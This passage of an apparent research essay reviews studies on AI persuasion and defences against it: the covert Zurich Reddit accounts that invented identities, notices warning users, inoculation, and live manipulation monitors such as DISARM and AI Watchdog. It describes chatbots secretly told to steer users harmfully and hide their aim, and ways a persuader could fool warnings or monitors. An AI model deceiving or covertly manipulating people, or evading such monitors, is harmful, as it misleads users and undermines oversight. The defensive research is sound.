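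The AI accounts also made false claims about themselves. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments and found that 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which the AI didn't have. Earlier research on the same forum found that most human counterarguments contained no claim to authority of any kind. The released comments aren't labelled by experimental group, so it is hard to tell how much the false claims contributed to the comments' persuasiveness.

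Linch thinks this dishonesty makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. That is a good reason to take the result seriously as a warning. But the dishonesty also makes the percentile a poor measure of how well AI argues honestly.

### What the researchers did wrong

The forum banned undisclosed AI, and its users had not agreed to take part in research. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) wrote that they would have refused permission. They listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also reported that the researchers had replaced the arguments approved by the university's ethics commission with personalised ones without consulting the commission first.

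404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The prompt for the model that profiled users falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

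The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling users would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harm, but one of their accounts still claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape. The university described the risks as minimal but gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

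The harm may have gone beyond the people who received the comments. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if people don't trust that they are talking to other people. Losing that trust would matter for efforts to improve human judgment, because people practise it on forums like this one.

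### Noticing that persuasion is happening

Users in the eight-week experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot, but not that it was trying to persuade them. This differs from the Reddit accounts, which argued openly but hid who was speaking.

This matters for boosts, because a skill helps only if people notice when to use it. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a household budget has no obvious reason to look up a passing remark about tax policy. A person could check every remark, but would then lose much of the benefit of using the chatbot. Satisfaction with the advice is also a poor guide to when to check, as Sabour and Liu's participants showed.

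Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you may not be enough either. The Reddit users had asked for counterarguments, so they expected persuasion, but they did not know that the person with the moving experience was invented. According to the researchers, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

A filter can examine every message, including those that give a person no reason to be suspicious. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the rhetorical tactics in the Reddit comments. On a test of whether comments exploited common biases in reasoning, its labels matched those of human checkers about 95% of the time, although the researchers had already used the same test to improve its instructions. But a model that can label an appeal to personal experience can't detect from the text alone that the experience is invented.

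Covert persuasion spread over many conversations is harder to detect, because each remark may be reasonable by itself. A filter would need to record what the chatbot told the user over several weeks, or compare the chatbot's answers with those of an unmodified copy. Such a record would also be useful to a persuader, since the Zurich team built its profiles from this kind of history.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains covert persuasion, and a filter catches all of these but also wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. It would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. Users would soon learn to ignore the warnings, and a filter that rewrote flagged replies would alter about ten honest ones for each dishonest one.

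### Stronger and more trusted assistants

The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment could try to persuade users only when its subject came up, whereas an assistant that prepares someone's morning news summary can choose the subject itself. A larger share of people would then encounter the argument, even if the argument was no better. A more capable model might also be more persuasive each time, for instance by remembering which reasons a user had found convincing on other subjects.

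Trust could matter more than skill. Eight weeks is short compared with the years someone might rely on an assistant for help with medical questions, work and money. An assistant with a long record of good advice could save its influence for one important decision, as in the example of the politician's AI adviser. An average across thousands of ordinary users would not reveal this danger, because the persuader might need to influence only a few officials.

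Even a small average effect can matter if it is widespread. One percentage point in an electorate of 50 million is half a million people, and some elections are closer than that. To achieve this, a campaign would need to control a chatbot that people already use, not just buy advertisements. The risk therefore comes mainly from the companies that run popular chatbots and from anyone able to tamper with them.

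These are reasons not to treat the 1-point result as a limit, but they don't show that the larger effects will appear. People also get their political views from family, friends and experience, which an assistant doesn't control. A user who catches a trusted assistant in one lie may also stop believing the rest of what it says. The ceiling argument needs evidence that AI's influence on real decisions is growing, and better scores in short experiments don't provide it.

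A more informative experiment would covertly alter an assistant that people already rely on and track their decisions for a year or more. After the Zurich case, researchers could hardly do this without consent, and asking for consent would give participants a reason for suspicion that ordinary users don't have.

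## A warning before the conversation and other training in resistance

The users in the eight-week experiment had no reason to suspect their chatbot. An easy boost would be to warn people just before they start talking. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a four-sentence notice that takes less than half a minute to read. It explains that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can have motives besides informing people. Someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and it may then present only one side of an issue. Americans who read the notice changed their minds about half as much as those who did not.

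### Two experiments with one notice

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Before and after the conversation, they answered four questions about building and zoning and chose which of two campaigning nonprofits should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

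The notice reduced the shift in attitudes by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, although the second result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Orchinik and Rand estimate from both experiments together that the notice cut the shift by 48.1%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%.

The real protection may be somewhat greater. The chatbot nearly always opposed the person's starting view, so some of the movement could be extreme answers drifting back towards the middle, as they tend to when researchers ask the same question twice. A notice can't prevent this drift. People who saw no notice moved by an average of 8.4 points. If 2 of those points were drift, the notice removed about 63% of the actual persuasion.

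General trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which is too little to distinguish from zero. This matters because a notice that discouraged people from using AI at all would deprive them of a useful source of information.

A third group in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue. This warning cut the shift by 3.5 points, barely more than the general notice did. More people quit after being assigned this longer notice (12%, against 8% with no notice), but leaving the group out lowers the overall estimate only to 45.9%.

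If naming the direction of persuasion adds little to a general notice, protecting people becomes much easier. Only someone who knows a chatbot's instructions can disclose its aim, but a school or a browser company could show the general notice without the persuader's help. However, each of these two estimates has a margin of error of more than three points, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile benefit from naming the direction.

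### Labels and statements of purpose

Telling people only that they are dealing with AI does much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, even though nearly 95% of the people who saw it believed it. However, calling the AI an expert may have offset any distrust, and the experiment took place in July 2024, when people had less experience of chatbots.

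In a newer experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) recruited 1,500 UK adults for live conversations with a GPT-5.6 model, each about one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive and gave the model the instructions that had worked best in the large 2025 study of persuasive AI. The model moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group moved by only 6.3 points after seeing the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

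The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The chatbot's purpose was new information, and people who knew it reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than the group with no label, so they didn't escape persuasion by leaving early.

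Stating the chatbot's purpose halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment but added almost no protection in Orchinik and Rand's. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the statement with a bare AI label, whereas Orchinik and Rand compared it with a notice that had already raised the possibility of persuasion. Most of the protection seems to come from learning that a chatbot may have an agenda, and much less from learning the details.

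In the experiments on conspiracy theories, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. A person discussing the death penalty can reasonably assume that a one-sided chatbot is leaving out good arguments for the other side, but someone who believes that the moon landings were faked has fewer good arguments to imagine. If this explanation is right, warnings weaken one-sided cases more than well-founded ones, which is what a boost should do. But the warnings were also worded differently, which could explain the difference in results just as well.

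### A share of the effect or a fixed amount

If persuaders improve, the value of a warning depends on whether it removes a share of their effect or a fixed number of points. Orchinik and Rand pooled their results both ways, and got 48.1% and 2.06 points. If a chatbot moves unwarned people by R points, it moves warned people by:

- 0.519 × R, if the notice removes a share
- R − 2.06, if the notice removes a fixed amount

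| Effect without a notice (points) | Effect if the notice removes 48.1% | Effect if it removes 2.06 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8.42 (the average in these experiments) | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 13 (about what the best AI debaters achieved) | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| 30 (hypothetical) | 15.6 | 27.9 |

Against today's persuaders, either version is worth having. Against the hypothetical one, removing a fixed 2.06 points would hardly help.

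Even if the notice always removed the same share of AI's effect, it would only postpone the problem. A persuader about 1.9 times as strong (1 / 0.519, or 1.6 to 2.5 given the margin of error) would move warned people as far as the present one moves unwarned people. If AI's effect grew by 10% a year, reaching that strength would take about seven years. A notice that removed 2.06 points would delay the problem by a little over two years.

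The two estimates seem to conflict, because 2.06 is only 24% of 8.42. Yet both could come from a notice that always removes the same share. Imagine two topics on which it removes exactly half of the effect. On one, the chatbot moves people by 4 points and the notice removes 2. On the other, the chatbot moves people by 16 points and the notice removes 8. The average in percentages is 50%, however much each topic counts. The average in points depends on the weights, and this kind of analysis gives more weight to more precise results. If the first topic gets nine tenths of the weight, the pooled reduction is:

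0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 points

That looks small beside the average effect of 10 points, even though the notice halved the effect on both topics. Something similar probably happened in the real data. The housing experiment, where the notice removed 1.8 points, produced two estimates, each based on about 1,000 people. The other experiment produced 30 estimates, each based on only about 50 people.

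The results across topics also favour the view that the notice removes a constant share of the effect, rather than a constant number of points. A notice that always removed 2.06 points would remove about half of a 4-point effect but only an eighth of a 16-point one, so the percentage removed would vary widely. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in that percentage across topics and studies, but with so few people on each topic, they could easily have missed some.

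Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result suggests the same thing. Their disclosure removed 6.8 points, more than three times 2.06, but about half of the chatbot's effect. It also worked both on the half of their issues where people were easier to persuade and on the half where they were harder to persuade. Their disclosure was more explicit than Orchinik and Rand's notice, so the comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner test would show the same notice to people facing a weak persuader and a strong one on the same topics.

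### Teaching people to argue back

In experiments on topics such as when to exercise, Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think their opponent is an AI. They use fewer words like "but" and "however" and give fewer reasons for their own view.

Arguing back protects people from persuasion because it makes them come up with their own reasons, whereas people who only listen hear the other side's reasons without recalling their own. For example, someone who defends exercising in the morning by saying that it is easier to get motivated then has reminded themselves why they do it.

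The habit proved easy to change. When Tomaino and a co-author told participants that the AI could be persuaded, the participants argued more and the AI lost some of its advantage. Giving them the explicit goal of persuading their partner had the same effect. When people read a message they could not answer, believing it came from an AI did not make them easier to persuade. This fits the finding by Gallegos and colleagues that labeling a written message as AI-generated made no difference to how persuasive it was.

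Tomaino's effect fits less well with an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025), which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite. Conversations about conspiracy theories in that experiment were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. The effect may depend on the subject, perhaps because people have more to say about their own exercise routine than about evidence they have just seen for the first time.

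Still, if one instruction can change a habit, the habit is not a fixed limit of human cognition. Of the two instructions, the goal of persuading the other side seems the better one to teach. The claim that an AI can be persuaded may be false, since a campaign can instruct its chatbot never to give in. Trying to persuade the chatbot makes sense even then, because it tests whether one's own view can be defended.

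No experiment has shown that people keep arguing back a month after such a lesson. They might also struggle against a chatbot that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, because composing an objection takes much longer than reading a claim. A more realistic lesson would teach people to pick one important claim and challenge it.

Training people to argue back also has a drawback, because people who argue back defend both right and wrong opinions. A parent with a mistaken fear of vaccines would become harder to correct as well as harder to manipulate.

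### Inoculation and how long it lasts

People need to remember a warning only briefly if it comes just before a conversation, but inoculation tries to prepare them further in advance. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccines (Komissarov, 2026, *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*). First, people have to realise that someone could undermine what they believe, which motivates them to defend it. Then they see a weakened version of the attack and learn how to answer it.

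Some inoculations rebut a particular claim, while others teach people to recognise techniques that work on any subject, such as scapegoating or misleading use of emotional language. In the game *Bad News*, players learn the techniques by spreading misinformation on a simulated social network. Researchers have also shown 90-second videos about such techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users, for roughly 5 cents a view.

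Most of these effects fade. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed 11,759 participants for up to a month across five experiments. In one, reading a misleading petition that suggests scientists disagree about human-caused climate change lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus by 4.8 percentage points. Among people who read an inoculation message before the petition, the estimates rose by 7.3 points. About half of the inoculation's effect remained after 8 days, and about 38% remained after 29 days.

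The game's effect was large at first, but nine days later the researchers could no longer reliably detect it. A short video about emotional language kept 78% of its effect after 29 days in one experiment, though its results were less consistent across experiments.

Booster sessions can slow the fading. In that video experiment, some people watched a second video after nine days:

| Second video | Effect left after 29 days |
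|---|---|
| None about misinformation | 78% |
| A repeat of the first | about 86% |
| A reminder of the threat only | about 86% |
| A reminder of how to spot the technique | 100% |

How much people remembered was a better predictor of their resistance than how motivated they felt. The video about the threat did not detectably improve memory or motivation. Maertens and colleagues conclude that people may need regular boosters, and warn that inoculation protects less than a medical vaccine and wears off faster.

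Reminders are easy to give, so fading alone isn't a reason to reject boosts, but it does make a single school lesson unlikely to protect someone for years. People would also have to keep agreeing to the reminders, and those who most need them may be the least interested.

Inoculation is harder to apply to chatbots. Most of the evidence comes from studies of headlines and social media posts, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether the skill transfers to conversations that mix manipulation with useful help. Someone trained to notice fearful language might find nothing to object to in an AI that persuades with information, like the one that beat champion debaters. They would need to learn about selective evidence, for instance by watching a chatbot make a convincing case for rent control and then an equally convincing case against it.

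Komissarov proposes something close to this, an AI literacy course in which students experience a model's failures firsthand. Komissarov argues that students who have been fooled by AI errors are more resistant than those who have only heard about them, but acknowledges that this is untested for AI. Orchinik and Rand's notice is a partial counterexample, since it halved persuasion without any such experience. Experience may still matter for lasting protection.

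### Better judgment or just more doubt

Misinformation researchers have argued for years over whether inoculation improves judgment or just makes people more suspicious. This matters because a person who believed nothing would be immune to persuasion but would not have good judgment.

Suppose someone reads 100 false headlines and 100 true ones, and rejects 60 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones as false. After training, they reject 70 of the false ones. If they still reject only 20 true headlines, they have become better at telling the two apart. If they now reject 30, they have mostly become more suspicious. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure the two changes separately.

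Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes a 2023 reanalysis of earlier inoculation studies, which found that inoculation made people more suspicious but no better at telling misinformation from reliable information. A separate team reached the same conclusion with its own data a year later. Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It covered 33 experiments and 37,025 people, and found that games and videos did help people tell the two apart without making them generally more sceptical.

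That is substantial evidence, but Stafford notes that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, more experiments of the same kind would not remove it. Stafford leans towards thinking that inoculation works.

Recognising a technique may also not be enough. In five studies with 7,286 people, cited by *AI Watchdog*, inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation, but it improved their ability to tell true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. The prompt is easy to provide, but the need for it suggests that people who learn to spot manipulation do not automatically use that skill to judge whether a claim is true.

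The same doubt applies to warnings about AI. Orchinik and Rand measured how much people changed their views, but not whether those changes were justified. It is encouraging that general trust in AI held steady, but people could keep that trust and still dismiss accurate political arguments along with misleading ones. Researchers could test for this by having some chatbots argue for well-supported conclusions and others for false ones, then checking whether the warning reduces persuasion more for the false ones.

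*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) offers early evidence that training can make people resist persuasion selectively. Playing the part of a language model in training made participants less susceptible to persuasive AI overall, and their responses suggested that they were discriminating between kinds of persuasion rather than rejecting all of it. They also learned more about AI, but neither their self-reported knowledge nor their trust in AI explained the protection, so nobody knows which part of the training to strengthen. The research also gives a reason to test boosts on real people, because AI-to-AI persuasion tests may overstate how easily humans give in.

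### How high the limit on boosts might be

The ceiling argument's second premise is that fixed human capacities limit what boosts can do. These experiments show that untrained people are well below any such limit, since reading four sentences removed about half of a chatbot's effect without expanding anyone's memory. We can therefore infer little about what prepared listeners could do from how poorly unprepared ones perform against AI.

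Halving the effect would also be a substantial achievement. If the notice worked equally well against the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the AI's effect would fall from about 13 points to 6.7, roughly what professional canvassers achieved with unwarned listeners. To regain its 13-point effect on people who had seen the notice, the AI would have to move unwarned people by about 25 points, whereas the best set-up in the 2025 experiments reached about 16.

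But researchers have not tested warnings or inoculation against those 2026 systems. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closest, with a chatbot that changed people's views about as much as those systems did, on issues chosen because people were persuadable on them. Even there, the chatbot could not tell who had seen its instructions. A real persuader could ask users whether they had seen a notice, or a user might mention it. The persuader could then appear to show the honesty that the notice had taught people to want, by admitting that chatbots are sometimes biased, presenting a weak version of the opposing case and inviting the user to check a few carefully chosen facts.

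People will also soon stop reading a notice that appears every time they ask for a recipe, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of their disclosure may weaken as people get used to it. Showing notices only before political conversations would help, but users would get no warning when a chatbot brings up politics during some other task. Live warnings could be more selective, if a monitor can detect when they are needed.

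Combining boosts might raise the limit. If two measures each independently removed 48.1% of the effect, 27% would remain, and a persuader would have to become 3.7 times as strong to cancel them. But warnings, inoculation and Tomaino's instructions probably overlap, because they all seem to work partly by making people argue back. A second measure may therefore add little for someone who is already arguing back.

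The premise is probably still true in the sense that matters most to its supporters. No experiment has found a boost that blocks a larger share of the persuader's effect as the persuader gets stronger, and without one, a persuader that keeps improving will eventually overcome the boost. How soon depends on how quickly AI gets better at persuasion, and progress looks slow in short conversations. It could happen much sooner with a trusted adviser like the politician's, because each accurate report gives the politician a reason to take the notice less seriously.

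## Two assistants that flag manipulation during a conversation

A live monitor checks each of a chatbot's replies as it arrives, so it can point out which ones to distrust, which a notice shown before the conversation can't do. In 2026, researchers tested two such monitors. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October) describes DISARM, an interface that labels a chatbot's tactics and hidden motives. People who used it moved 78% less towards the view the chatbot was secretly promoting. *AI Watchdog* (August) describes a cartoon dog that barks at manipulative messages. People followed 53.7% of a chatbot's recommendations with the dog, compared with 71.7% without it.

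### What DISARM's users saw

For the first three replies, users saw an ordinary chatbot. Then a notice appeared in the middle of the screen, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in its latest reply. Tags also marked earlier replies that had used a manipulative tactic, so users could see that the manipulation had already begun.

After a short tutorial, users could consult the labels or ignore them:

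- A tag under each manipulative reply gave the type of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social.
- Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic (one of 17, such as flattery or false scarcity), explained how it might work and identified the hidden motive behind it.
- A summary in the style of a nutrition label gave the share of replies that had used a tactic, and described what a healthier assistant would have done.

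Interviews with 12 people who tried an early version shaped this design. That version had a permanent side panel listing every tactic, which people found overwhelming and rarely used. They preferred the tags. One said the tags had put a name to a feeling of being pushed.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In the main experiment, 488 participants in the United States asked a chatbot for everyday advice. The chatbot, built on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The researchers adapted the chatbot from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) and chose eight topics on which the original had moved people the most.

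A control group of 250 people used the chatbot without DISARM, and 238 used it with DISARM. Everyone rated a statement about their topic from 0 to 100 before and after sending seven to ten messages. The control group moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view, and the DISARM group moved 3.3:

(15.3 − 3.3) / 15.3 = 78%

Given the margin of error, the 12-point difference could be anywhere from about 8 to 16 points, so DISARM may have prevented only half of the shift or nearly all of it. Some of the shift may also have been drift towards the middle of the scale, because the system offered people topics on which they had given low ratings. If 2 points in each group were drift, DISARM removed 90% of the chatbot's actual influence.

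The labels changed people's opinion of the chatbot even more than their plans. On a seven-point scale, trust in its good intentions was 3.5 with DISARM and 5.0 without. Willingness to act on its advice was 3.2 with DISARM and 4.2 without.

Afterwards, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim. The control group's willingness to act on the advice fell only to 3.6, while the DISARM group's fell to 2.8. This suggests that giving people the same information later cannot fully replace a warning during the conversation, perhaps because by then they have made the advice part of their own thinking.

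The experience also lowered both groups' trust in AI assistants in general, though the belief that assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell clearly only in the DISARM group. The notice that Orchinik and Rand tested caused no detectable loss of trust in AI.

### How users pushed back

The researchers sorted the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent into 16 strategies, which fall into five groups:

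| What the user did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Went along with the chatbot | 40.5% |
| Disputed its claims, for instance with a counterexample or a demand for sources | 28.4% |
| Tried to change its behaviour, for instance by asking for other options or refusing a suggestion | 24.0% |
| Expressed disbelief, unease or anger | 7.0% |
| Challenged its motives | 4.6% |

(Some messages belong to more than one group.)

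Users disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives. Those who went along with it more often tended to end up closer to its view, while those who disputed its claims or expressed disbelief tended to move less. Questioning its motives was not reliably linked to which way people moved.

People who were unconvinced from the start had more reason to argue, so the table doesn't show that people should argue about the facts rather than accuse the chatbot. It also includes messages that people sent before the notice appeared, and the researchers didn't sort the control group's messages, so nobody knows how much of the pushback the labels caused.

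DISARM did not suggest replies. The researchers think a future version could help users ask for evidence or the other side of the argument. They also think the chatbot should have to respond, for instance by dropping its hidden aim when a user objects, so that people don't have to keep defending themselves.

### Labels taken from the manipulator's own plan

DISARM had information about the manipulator that a real monitor would not have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan choosing at most one tactic and one hidden motive, and DISARM took its labels from this plan. The researchers did this to test whether good labels help people, without a detector's mistakes affecting the result. But a campaign or a dishonest shop would not hand over its chatbot's plans, so a monitor on someone's phone would have to work from the text of the conversation.

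The researchers had tried that first. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and compared their labels with an AI classifier's using kappa, a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49), and the classifier hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). A better model might do better, but the disagreement between the two people suggests that the text often doesn't show which label is right. The same compliment, for example, can be a calculated tactic or ordinary politeness.

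The plan also revealed the chatbot's aim, which may be more useful than naming its tactics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's effect by showing people its instructions, and they estimate that this reduced persuasion on all 60 issues they tested. But they point out that the disclosure depends on what the chatbot's operator reports, and could mislead people unless it is legally binding and auditable.

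However, much of DISARM's benefit might not have required inside information. Its users first saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Orchinik and Rand's experiments used a similar general notice, and also naming the chatbot's side added little. Since DISARM's users received the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Giving another group only the notice would show how much the plan contributed.

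DISARM also didn't have to determine whether a chatbot was manipulative, because every participant talked to a manipulative one. The 78% therefore estimates what an almost ideal monitor could achieve against a manipulative chatbot. It doesn't measure how often a less reliable monitor would turn people against good advice.

### A dog that barks at manipulative messages

AI Watchdog had to work from the conversation alone. In the experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. The researchers had scripted ten "dark patterns", which are ways of steering users against their own interests. Each task contained one example of each of these:

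- flattering the user
- favouring one brand or product over another
- claiming human feelings or memories
- slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised
- giving harmful advice, such as putting clients' names in the presentation

After each one, participants had to make a choice. In Paris, for example, the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that had lower ratings and cost more than another nearby.

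The researchers divided people into five groups of 30. Two groups learned about the five patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write a manipulative message. Two other groups had no briefing, but the dog sat beside their conversation and barked when it detected a pattern. It named the pattern and asked a question about the message, without judging whether the advice was good. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type an answer before continuing.

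| Protection | Recommendations followed | Manipulative messages flagged by users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning at the moment | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning at the moment and required answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the simple warnings made a statistically significant difference to how often people followed the recommendations. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the people who received simple warnings.

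This doesn't establish that simple warnings are better than the alternatives. The two briefings cut compliance by about 12 points, an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the two kinds of warning could also be chance. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

The researchers had expected the required answer to help most, because making people stop and think has reduced overreliance on AI in some one-off decisions. They suggest that writing answers in the middle of a conversation may have distracted people from the chatbot's messages or led them to justify choices they were already inclined to make, but they did not measure either effect. Having to write an answer after every warning would annoy most people, and there is no evidence yet that the extra effort helps.

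### How often the dog was right

The dog used Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download, to classify each message. The model was the best of nine candidates and agreed with the researchers' script on 92% of messages in the selection test. During the experiment, agreement fell to about 80%.

In the group with simple warnings, each person saw 10 messages with a scripted manipulation pattern and 18 without one. On average, the classifier missed 1.3 of the 10 and raised 4.1 false alarms among the 18. Each person therefore received about 13 warnings, nearly a third of them false. The script is an imperfect standard because the chatbot sometimes failed to follow it, but two people who checked a sample each found manipulation in 88% of the scripted messages and only 2% of the others.

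Real alarms would be much rarer in ordinary use, where most replies are presumably honest. Suppose that one reply in 100 is manipulative and the error rates stay the same:

- real alarms: 1 × 0.87 = 0.87
- false alarms: 99 × 0.23 = about 23

That is about 26 false alarms for every real one.

The test was also easy because the classifier had definitions of the same five patterns that the chatbot had instructions to use, and some of the examples were blatant, such as a chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread. DISARM's failed classifier had to detect 17 tactics from a chatbot that the researchers had deliberately made subtle. Performance also varies greatly between tactics. Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense*, found that older language models easily detected appeals to authority and fear but often missed attacks on someone's reputation and red herrings, which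 distract from the real issue. A persuader with information about a monitor's weaknesses could choose the tactics that the monitor often misses.

### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted manipulative messages. People who received simple warnings followed fewer recommendations than the unprotected group, but did not flag significantly more messages. This may partly be because they saw no need to flag a message the assistant had just warned them about. But when the researchers asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, the warned group did not report more than the unprotected group either.

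The warning may have worked by interrupting people. Someone about to accept the hotel the chatbot recommended might stop, look at the ratings and pick the other one. They would have made a better choice, but they may attribute it to the ratings and never think of the chatbot as manipulative.

In other studies, people noticed the influence and still went along with it. Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked for promotion. When a chatbot actively promoted these books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search engine that listed them near the top. Adding a warning and "Sponsored" labels raised people's accuracy at identifying the promoted books from 17.9% to 35.1%, but 55.5% still chose one, and the drop from 61.2% was too small to distinguish from chance. *Experimental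 Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) found that 61% of people noticed a shopping assistant's steering, but it still influenced their choices.

One reason is that knowing someone is pushing a product doesn't tell you whether the product is bad. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average, and a reader who liked the sound of one had little reason to refuse it. Another reason is that resisting requires an alternative. A person who distrusts everything a chatbot says about a hotel still has to book somewhere, and the chatbot's description may be the only detailed one they have.

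Courses that teach people to spot manipulation tactics should therefore be judged by what their students decide afterwards, not just by whether they can spot the tactics. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who were better at telling real headlines from fake ones flagged slightly more messages, but there was no sign that they followed fewer recommendations.

Tactics may also be a poor guide to which conversations are dangerous, since flattery can fail and a plain sentence with no recognisable tactic can change someone's mind. Shen and colleagues applied several existing methods of detecting manipulation to 1,035 conversations and compared the results with how far each person's beliefs had moved. For nearly all the methods, the correlation was within 0.05 of zero. Language models did better when asked to predict the person's final belief directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between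 the predicted and actual shifts.

Training may still be useful. The AI Watchdog briefings may well have helped, and DISARM's users recognised the chatbot's bias and resisted it. But training might work better if it taught people how to make the decision instead of how to spot the tactic, for example by looking up one alternative before accepting a recommendation. People followed the chatbot least often (29% of the time) when it favoured one of two named options, possibly because they could easily compare the two. They followed it most often (77%) after flattery, which they rarely flagged.

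### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

DISARM's labels prevented 78% of the change in belief. AI Watchdog's simple warnings reduced the share of recommendations people followed by 18 percentage points from 71.7%, a relative reduction of 25%. These figures measure different outcomes, so they are not evidence that DISARM is three times as effective.

People also follow many recommendations from honest assistants. Accepting a suggestion that comes after a compliment doesn't prove that the compliment worked, and no group in the AI Watchdog experiment used a chatbot without dark patterns. The effect of the warnings depends on how many recommendations people would have followed from such a chatbot:

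| Followed without manipulation (hypothetical) | Added by manipulation | Removed by simple warnings | Share of manipulation's effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.7 points | 18 points | 25% |
| 50% | 21.7 points | 18 points | 83% |
| 60% | 11.7 points | 18 points | More than all of it |

In the last case, the warnings would have led people to reject suggestions they would have accepted from an honest assistant. This might be healthy caution or a loss of useful advice, depending on how good the suggestions were.

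The two results also cannot be ranked against the 48.1% reduction from Orchinik and Rand's advance notice, which concerned political arguments rather than hidden aims in everyday advice. The persuaders and participants differed too, and only DISARM had access to the persuader's plan. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to a notice, a monitor, both or neither, with the same chatbot and the same measure of success. It should also include an honest chatbot, to show which protection interferes least with good advice.

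### The person decides, but a machine has to notice

The ceiling argument applies only partly to a live monitor, because software can check every reply and should get better at this as AI improves. But the person still makes the final decision, and the monitor doesn't make them any faster or better informed. If a persuader makes dozens of claims in a few minutes, even perfectly accurate flags could arrive faster than anyone can consider them.

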